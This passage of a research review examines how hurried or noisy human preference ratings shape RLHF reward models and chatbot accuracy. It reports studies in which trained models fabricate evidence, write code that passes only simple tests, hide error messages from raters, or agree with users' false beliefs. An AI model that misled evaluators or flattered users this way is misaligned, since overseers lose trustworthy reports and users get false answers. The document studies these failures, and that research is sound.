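Training on each label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other answer's, and the change is larger when the model's current scores make that choice less likely. Suppose the reward model scores the better answer two points higher. A wrong label then narrows the gap with a strength of 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 with which a correct label widens it. If about 12% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the two effects balance and the gap stops growing.

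If a share p of raters choose answer A over answer B, the best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for A and B is log(p / (1 − p)). This gap is about 2 points when p is 88%, zero at 50%, and −0.85 at 30%. The formula has no term for whether the raters are right.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a share p of raters mean to choose A, but each label has the same chance ε (the Greek letter epsilon) of flipping to the other answer. A rater who clicks the wrong button makes this kind of mistake. A wins if a rater meant A and the label didn't flip, which has probability p(1 − ε), or if the rater meant B and the label did flip, which has probability (1 − p)ε. Adding the two gives A's share of the recorded labels:

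ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If 90% of raters intend to choose answer A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, A wins 74% of the time. The reward model's fitted gap between the two answers falls from 2.2 points to just over one. Random flips at rate ε multiply A's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, so A stays ahead as long as ε is below one half.

The developer can make up for the weaker signal by collecting more labels. For close comparisons, the number needed grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. That means nearly three times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, about six times as many at 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

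Im and Li (2025) prove a related result in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* for methods that train a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. When the two kinds of example in the data are easy to tell apart, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new pairs until the flip rate gets close to one half. How close depends on √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels, and on a factor that grows when the examples are more spread out. The square-root term is 0.083 for 1,000 labels and 0.011 for 100,000.

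A developer who knows ε can also reverse its effect. In the example, (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 recovers the original 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) builds the same correction into the loss. The corrected loss is 1 − ε times the loss for the recorded label minus ε times the loss for the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5, the labels are pure noise and the divisor is zero, so the correction can't recover anything.

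### Systematic errors can reverse it

Raters who don't check the answers usually choose by tone, length and general impression rather than at random, and this can lead them to prefer the false answer.

Take a pair in which one answer is true and the other is false. Each rater checks with probability v and then picks the true answer. Otherwise the rater picks whichever answer looks better, and the true one looks better with probability q. The true answer therefore wins with probability:

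v + (1 − v)q

The table shows what happens on a misleading pair, where the true answer looks better to only 30% of raters (q = 0.3), assuming that raters judge independently.

| Share of raters who check | True answer's share of labels | Majority of 11 raters is right | Majority of 101 raters is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 37% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
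| 50% | 65% | 85% | 99.9% |

Let v be the share of raters who check the answers, and q the share of the others who think the true answer looks better. If q is below one half, the majority favours the false answer on average whenever v is below (0.5 − q) / (1 − q), and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. This threshold is about 0.29 when q is 0.3, and rises to about 0.44 when q is 0.1, so 44% of raters would have to check. If q is at least one half, the majority isn't wrong on average even when nobody checks.

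A shorter time limit can therefore have a small or very large effect, depending on the starting value of v. If v falls from 100% to 70%, the true answer's share of labels falls to 79%, and the reward model still learns to prefer it. If the same 30-point drop takes v from 50% to 20%, the true answer's share falls from 65% to 44%, and the reward model learns to score the false answer higher.

Correcting for random flips can make systematic error worse. Suppose 10% of pairs are misleading and 63% of their labels are wrong, while 10% of labels on the remaining pairs are wrong, so that 15.3% of all labels are wrong. If the developer corrects every pair for a flip rate of 15.3%, the true answer's share on misleading pairs falls from 37% to 31%.

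A reward model also applies the same settings to many pairs, so similar pairs can outweigh a misleading one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this effect for prompts in which the user states a false belief. It pairs an answer that agrees with the user with one that corrects them, and calculates the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, log(p / (1 − p)) as before. If the average over all such pairs is positive, the reward model gives agreeing answers higher scores on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

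The average preference across pairs can favor a different kind of answer than most of the pairs do. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences add up to 1.8 and the strong one counts for −2.9, so the answers that correct the user score higher on average. A few obvious errors that nearly every rater catches can thus offset many subtle ones that raters miss, at least when the reward model treats the pairs as alike.

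Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. For each prompt, they had a chatbot write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and compared the two sets' average scores. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This is direct evidence that reward models can give false answers higher scores than correct ones, but it doesn't show that hurried rating is the cause. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception.

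Raters on one project often share a timer, a vendor and a set of instructions, so they could make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse this problem for raters under stress. If a fraction f of ratings come from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12 points.

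The rise of f × δ survives averaging even if raters make their mistakes independently. When mistakes are correlated, the developer also has less information than the number of raters suggests. For N raters in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is:

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, they are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Their hypothesis concerns distress, so applying it to deadlines goes beyond what they proposed.

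### Many quick ratings or a few careful ones

A short time limit buys more ratings for the same money, and the extra ratings can more than make up for the lower accuracy of each one. Suppose a developer has one hour of rater time for a pair of answers. It can collect 20 three-minute ratings or four 15-minute ratings, and it takes the majority verdict, splitting ties evenly.

| Ratings in the hour | Accuracy of each rating | Chance that the majority is right |
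|---|---|---|
| 20 quick | 60% | 81% |
| 4 careful | 85% | 94% |
| 20 quick | 70% | 97% |

Quick, three-minute ratings are the better choice only if they are more than about 67% accurate. A difference of ten percentage points reverses the choice, so a developer would have to measure the accuracy of quick ratings first.

These results assume that errors are independent. Suppose quick raters are still right 70% of the time on average, but each is right 80% of the time on easy pairs, which make up 80% of the total, and only 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. The majority of 20 is then right on nearly all of the easy pairs and hardly any of the misleading ones, or about 81% of pairs overall instead of 97%. Four careful ratings would do better if checking makes raters 85% accurate on the misleading pairs too.

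Developers often collect just one label per pair and rely on the reward model to average over similar pairs. The trade-off between quick and slow labels is much the same as with several labels per pair. If errors are random flips, the value of a batch is roughly the number of labels times (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. Four slow labels at 85% accuracy are then worth about 2.0, compared with 0.8 for 20 quick labels at 60% accuracy and 3.2 for 20 at 70%. The quick labels also cover 20 pairs instead of four, which may help the reward model with unfamiliar prompts.

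*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested this trade-off by training language models on classification tasks with labels of differing quality and cost. Depending on the conditions, the best choice was many cheap labels, a few good ones, or a mixture. In the middle range where a mixture was best, it gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than either kind alone. This suggests that a developer needn't give every rating task the same time limit, although the tasks in the study had right answers and many chatbot rating tasks don't.

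### Experiments that add wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) deliberately corrupted preference labels to test how much error training can tolerate. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its choices as correct. A smaller language model then wrote pairs of answers. They labelled each pair with the reward model's choice, then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They trained the smaller model directly on these labels and counted how often its new answers beat its old ones.

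When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong but did harm at 50%. This pattern fits the rule for randomly flipped labels, under which a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels at a 10% error rate as with error-free labels, and 100 times as many at 45%.

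Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: labels flipped with a fixed probability, errors concentrated on close pairs, and labels from a reward model with random noise added to its scores. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. But none of them favoured false answers over true ones, as raters can when a false answer sounds confident, so the result doesn't show that systematic error is equally tolerable.

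Wu ran a similar test on reward models, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with about 160,000 training pairs. He swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs and trained two reward models of different sizes. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%.

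Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model when Wu swapped 10% of labels. Random flips shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing which one scores higher, so a developer who monitors accuracy alone could miss the damage. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when Wu swapped 30% of labels.

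In Wu's experiment, the damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When he swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, the reward models kept most of what they had learned, but when he swapped the 30% with the narrowest gaps, they lost nearly all of it. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that the kind of error made little difference, though Wu's test was more extreme because he swapped every one of the closest pairs. If hurried raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, such as two fluent answers that differ in one date, an overall error rate could understate the harm.

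Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so the picks would have seemed to its developer to be improving.

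Replacing labels at random does less damage than swapping them, because about half of the random replacements are right by chance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The score fell to 76% when half of the training labels were randomised, and to 53%, close to chance, when all of them were.

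Larger datasets seem to help as the formulas predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the trend found with perfect labels persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong. Its theory predicts the same trend with noisy labels, but only if there are more comparisons. The errors came from the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes mistakes more likely when two answers are close in quality but always favors the better answer on average.

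Errors can do more harm in training when a program rewards answers that match an answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong entries in the key, and performance was measurably worse when 20% to 30% of them were wrong. This matters for raters who write or confirm reference answers, but the experiment didn't use preference labels.

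All of these experiments start from labels or scores the researchers treat as correct. Gao and colleagues' large reward model learned from human preferences, and Wu's swaps were added to any errors already in HH-RLHF. Any false belief the original raters shared would count as true in both experiments.

### How often raters agree

To compare these error rates with real ones, researchers can look at how often raters agree. If two raters each make random errors at rate ε on a question with a right answer, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

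agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Wu had 50 people compare answers from HH-RLHF, and they agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time. He also cites 63% agreement between researchers and the dataset's original raters. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between pairs of annotators on 300 samples. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had originally called one answer much better (74%) than slightly better (59%).

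| Comparison | Agreement | Error rate if all errors were random |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF labels and Wu's participants | 56% | 33% |
| HH-RLHF labels and researchers | 63% | 25% |
| The same people three days apart, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% | 20% |
| Pairs of annotators in *TaP* | Nearly 80% | 11% |

The last column is a rough guide, since it assumes that both sides are equally reliable and that every disagreement is a mistake. People can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. But if raters share an error, agreement rises and the formula underestimates the error rate.

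Published estimates of the error rate vary even more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF and adds that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Gao and colleagues cite error rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers judging answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Random errors would do little harm to a developer's reward model at the lower end of these estimates, but near 40% each additional error would do substantial harm.

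Agreement figures don't show how much rating error comes from hurry, and unclear instructions can cause much of it. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set that includes images, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. Better instructions raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 61% to 75%. If all the errors were random, this would mean each annotator's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%.

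Reviewers may not be able to spot a bad label by reading the rater's written justification. In 200 of the comparisons in Wu's study, participants were asked to justify their choice but were secretly shown the answer they had rejected. They missed the switch 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

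### Raters who see only part of the evidence

A rater who runs out of time has to guess whether the unchecked claims are true. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns from people in a similar position, who see only part of what an AI system did. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace each answer's true value with the value the rater expects from what they saw:

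P(A beats B) = σ(β × (expected value of A − expected value of B))

The number β measures how reliably the rater picks the option with the higher expected value. The reward model learns these expected values, and even unlimited comparisons don't bring them closer to the true values.

For example, suppose a specific claim is worth 1 point to the user if it is true and −2 if it is false, while a cautious answer is worth 0.5. A hurried rater who believes that 90% of such claims are true expects the specific answer to be worth 0.7 and tends to prefer it. If only 60% are true, the specific answer is actually worth −0.2 on average. With β at 1, the rater chooses it 55% of the time, while someone who knew the real rate but couldn't check the claim would choose it 33% of the time. The error comes entirely from the rater's belief about unchecked claims, so even a perfectly consistent rater could teach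 the reward model the wrong value.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages. If the rater doesn't suspect this, a log without errors looks better than one that shows a failure, and the ratings reward hiding the errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant makes its work look better than it is. A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant wastes effort proving it did the job. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any top-scoring behaviour that isn't actually the best must involve at least one of these faults.

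Knowing exactly what raters believe wouldn't always solve the problem, because when two outcomes look identical to the rater, the ratings can reveal only an average of their values. Likewise, if no rater has time to open a citation, the labels can't distinguish a real citation from a well-made fake. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues adjusted the learning process for what the rater could see. The system learned the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

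An unchecked claim has the same effect on the label whether the evidence was hidden from the rater or was available but not looked up because of a short time limit. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem extends beyond hidden evidence to any setting in which people give feedback under significant uncertainty.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a follow-up to Lang and colleagues' work, suggests that during training the reward model should be shown only what the rater saw, so that it can't link the ratings to details the rater never noticed. This is harder to apply to chatbot answers, because the rater and the reward model read the same text but differ in what they know about the subject. A reward model may have learned enough from its earlier training to detect a false date that hurried raters missed, but training on their labels still pushes it to score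 the answer with that date higher.

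## What training on flawed ratings does to a chatbot's accuracy

A reward model's mistakes affect users only if the chatbot learns to write the answers that the reward model overrates. Training makes this likely because it favours high-scoring answers, so a rare mistake can become a common one. Suppose one in 100 of a chatbot's answers is false but so convincing that it gets the reward model's top score. A developer who generates 64 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score has a 47% chance of keeping a false one.

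RLHF has a similar effect, so a developer can't work out how often the trained chatbot will be wrong from the share of wrong labels in the feedback data. To find out, researchers have to train a model and check its answers.

### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two language models on flawed ratings. Each model had seven billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. The researchers then gave people a limited time to judge answers from before and after the training.

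One model answered questions about long passages from a collection called QuALITY. For each question, it chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs for problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and check the results. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

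Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people who judged answers and arguments about such passages with no time limit. Another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots and choose the better one.

There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers studied how people checked programs in a pilot study. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

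For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had dropped applicants who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be using ChatGPT. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

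The evaluators also had a financial incentive to be accurate. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour for someone who uses all three minutes. For programs, a verdict given with full confidence earned them $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
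|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The first column of figures shows the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. In the worst case, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

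Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. They rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% of the programmers, although with only ten programmers that last result was barely statistically significant. Evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

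### How wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was often nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently, and its logical errors were harder to spot. In one argument about open-access journals, the trained model made up statistics, and the evaluator agreed with it, writing that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct.

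An evaluator could have looked for those statistics in the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, a passage of that length takes about 16 minutes to read, and an evaluator could read less than a fifth of it in three minutes. The trained model also quoted genuine text selectively, so evaluators who found the quotation could still miss the part of the story that contradicted it.

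Before training, the other model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One of these misled the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but did not mislead the evaluator.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. The programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The training reward did not include the evaluators' own tests, so the model had learned to pass simple tests in general.

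For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The models then became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, caused most of the problem.

### Whether hurried ratings caused the problem

Wen and colleagues list time constraints among the reasons why people's ratings differ from true correctness, but they gave everyone doing the same task the same time limit. The experiment therefore can't show how many of these evaluators would have caught the errors with half an hour, or whether the misleading answers would have fooled them anyway.

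The raters whose judgments trained the reward models had no time limit. One was trained on judgments from people who could take as long as they liked, and the false positive rate still rose by 24.1 percentage points. It rose by 23.5 points with Chatbot Arena votes, which Wen and colleagues suspect often take about a minute. If hurried ratings were the main cause, the rise should have been smaller with the unhurried judgments. The two sets of ratings differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, but it shows that a reward model can go wrong even when raters have no deadline.

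The result is more informative about measurement. A developer that used these evaluators to compare the two versions of the programming model would have seen approval rise by 14.3 points and released a model that was hardly any better. This problem affects even a company that, like Google, says it uses ratings to measure its systems. Developers who spot-check answers themselves may also miss the problem, because the same answers can mislead them.

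### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) cast doubt on the size of the effect in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task had access to the story. Each received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could learn what a convincing argument looks like but couldn't compare the argument with the story.

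The model being trained was given little of the story either. The code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A model in that position can't get a higher reward by being right more often, so it can only learn to argue better.

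Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose.

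The original researchers said the missing information was part of the design, because people who evaluate answers also have limited information. This argument has some merit. A rater who has three minutes for a 16-minute story may judge little except the argument, much like the reward model. But the rater can at least look up one quotation, and a developer has no reason to hide a text from the reward model if the chatbot is supposed to use it.

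Even perfectly accurate ratings couldn't have taught this reward model to recognise a correct answer to a new question about a story that was missing from its input. The damage came mostly from that omission, so the experiment can't be evidence that careless ratings caused it.

The critique has limits too. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model with only one of the three rewards, the one based on Chatbot Arena. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their more accurate model might still make its remaining errors more convincing. The critique is weaker for the programming task, where the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training a chatbot to please people gives it an incentive to mislead them, and object mainly to treating this experiment as typical of RLHF.

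### Learning to agree with the user

A chatbot can also score well by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. When users asked "Are you sure?", one early version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

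The problem has persisted in newer chatbots. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after users disagreed with them.

To find out whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. A language model described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and confidence, and a statistical model used these differences to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

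Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human ratings, on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they gave it a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The model scored the false answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

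Crowd workers showed a similar pattern when they compared false answers with explained corrections. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They weren't asked to hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. The researchers barred them from checking facts online or by other means, which left them much like workers whose deadline is too short for a search. No comparison group could look things up, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes a search would have prevented.

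Later evidence suggests that human ratings encourage sycophancy less than many people assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons and recorded whether the user's claim was valid. The model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judges' on 92% of 299 examples.

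The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a set of comparisons by people in five countries, designed to study differences in values.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
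| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, people preferred agreement more strongly when a factual claim was valid than when it was contested, as a developer would want. Alarmingly, though, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while the people in Community Alignment slightly preferred disagreement.

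Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this difference depends partly on who rates the answers and what the instructions ask for. They compared datasets and kinds of claim but not how long raters took, so time pressure may or may not have contributed. Even sound ratings could lead a reward model to favour the wrong answers. If most users' claims in the data are valid, raters will rightly favour agreement, and the reward model may then favour it even when the user is wrong.

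### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. Three days after completing the rollout, the company began withdrawing the update because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

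The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the chatbot felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results.

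The episode shows that quick feedback can make a commercial chatbot worse while making the change look like an improvement. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, because the feedback came from ordinary users who had no timer, no instructions to check facts and no pay at stake. They were judging answers to their own messages, so they had a reason to prefer answers that agreed with them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the updated chatbot made more factual errors, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

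### When human ratings improve accuracy

Training on human ratings can make a model more accurate even when the raters worked quickly. In the clearest example, Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, although the reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where voters don't have to check anything. The reward model was a language model that could read the story, and its instructions were to judge whether the argument was correct, so it didn't have to learn the facts from the votes.

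That help isn't available for many questions people ask chatbots. If a user asks about a drug interaction and no source comes with the question, the reward model has only what it learned in earlier training. The result shows that quick ratings needn't make a chatbot less accurate, but it may not apply when the evidence is on the web rather than supplied with the question.

Sharma and colleagues also found some improvement when they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. The chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake or give in to a wrong suggestion. In a harder test, they told a model to agree with misconceptions and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers to each. This reduced the share of answers that agreed, but for the hardest misconceptions about 75% still did, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward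 model that always preferred the truth.

RLHF can make a chatbot more accurate even when time pressure on raters has reduced the gain. Suppose a chatbot answers 60% of questions correctly before RLHF, 68% after training on hurried ratings, and 75% after training on careful ones. A developer that only compares the chatbot before and after training on hurried ratings will see an improvement of eight percentage points. It won't see the seven points lost to haste unless it also trains a version on careful ratings.

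### False statements with other causes

Chatbots would make false statements even if every rater had unlimited time. A language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If an obscure musician's birthday appears at most once in that text, the model may still produce a plausible date, because it was trained on many sentences about birthdays. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies were far less accurate for obscure people, which fits this explanation, although raters would also have needed longer to check answers about those people.

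In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model invented evidence even before RLHF, and Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so some of the problem in both cases came from earlier stages of training. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained. Flawed ratings can therefore leave in place errors that began earlier in training.

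Automatic tests can encourage guessing even when no raters are involved. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gets 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. A developer that selects models using a test without that penalty will favour models that guess. Raters who mark down hedged answers also encourage guessing, so the two causes can be hard to separate.

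AI judges are another possible source of error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down. They chose values that seemed likely to cause problems, so three points isn't a typical effect.

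Giving a chatbot information about its user can matter more than training it on flawed ratings. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. The models had no further training, so a change in the ratings could not have caused the increase.

### How much haste could explain

Since developers combine several training rewards, the harm from a bad rating depends on what else counts. OpenAI says that its rewards consider whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, among other things. Suppose a reward model learned from hurried raters scores a false answer 0.85 points above a true one, as it would if only 30% of raters chose the true answer. Suppose too that a separate check on correctness gives the true answer a two-point advantage. If the human ratings have weight w and the check has weight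 1 − w, the false answer wins only if:

0.85w > 2(1 − w)

The false answer wins only if w, the weight of the ratings, is above about 0.70. A developer that raised w from 0.65 to 0.75 would therefore make the false answer win, even though no rater had changed their mind. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update describes a shift of this kind. Without a check on correctness, the false answer wins at any weight above zero.

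Multiplying three shares gives a rough estimate of the proportion of a chatbot's false statements that come from rater haste. The figures below are guesses, because nobody has measured any of the three shares for a current commercial model.

| Share | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| False statements the chatbot could have avoided, by using what it knew or admitting doubt | 40% | 80% |
| Of those, statements that better human ratings would have prevented | 10% | 50% |
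| Of those, statements for which raters mainly needed more time | 20% | 60% |
| All false statements due to haste | 0.8% | 24% |

The evidence favours the lower half of this range for most subjects. Correctness checks and AI judges limit the influence of human ratings, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall preference for agreement. More time wouldn't fix every bad rating. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers apparently had no timer and still missed most factual errors. Wen and colleagues' untimed judgments didn't stop the model from becoming misleading, although the missing story makes that result hard to interpret.

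Even if raters' haste causes only a small share of a chatbot's false answers, it could affect many people. If 5% of answers contain a false statement and haste causes a tenth of those, it accounts for one wrong answer in every 200, or 5,000 a day for a chatbot that gives a million answers a day. The share could be much higher where developers rely on human ratings because they can't test answers automatically. This is the case for many of the medical and legal questions on which a wrong answer can do the most harm.

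## Ways to get more accurate ratings from limited time

The simplest way to improve hurried ratings is to give raters more time, but developers have to pay for every extra minute, and some raters wouldn't use it to check facts. Developers can also change the task, the pay or the help that raters get. Few researchers have tested these changes under time limits, so how much they would help hurried raters often has to be inferred.

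### Asking about accuracy separately

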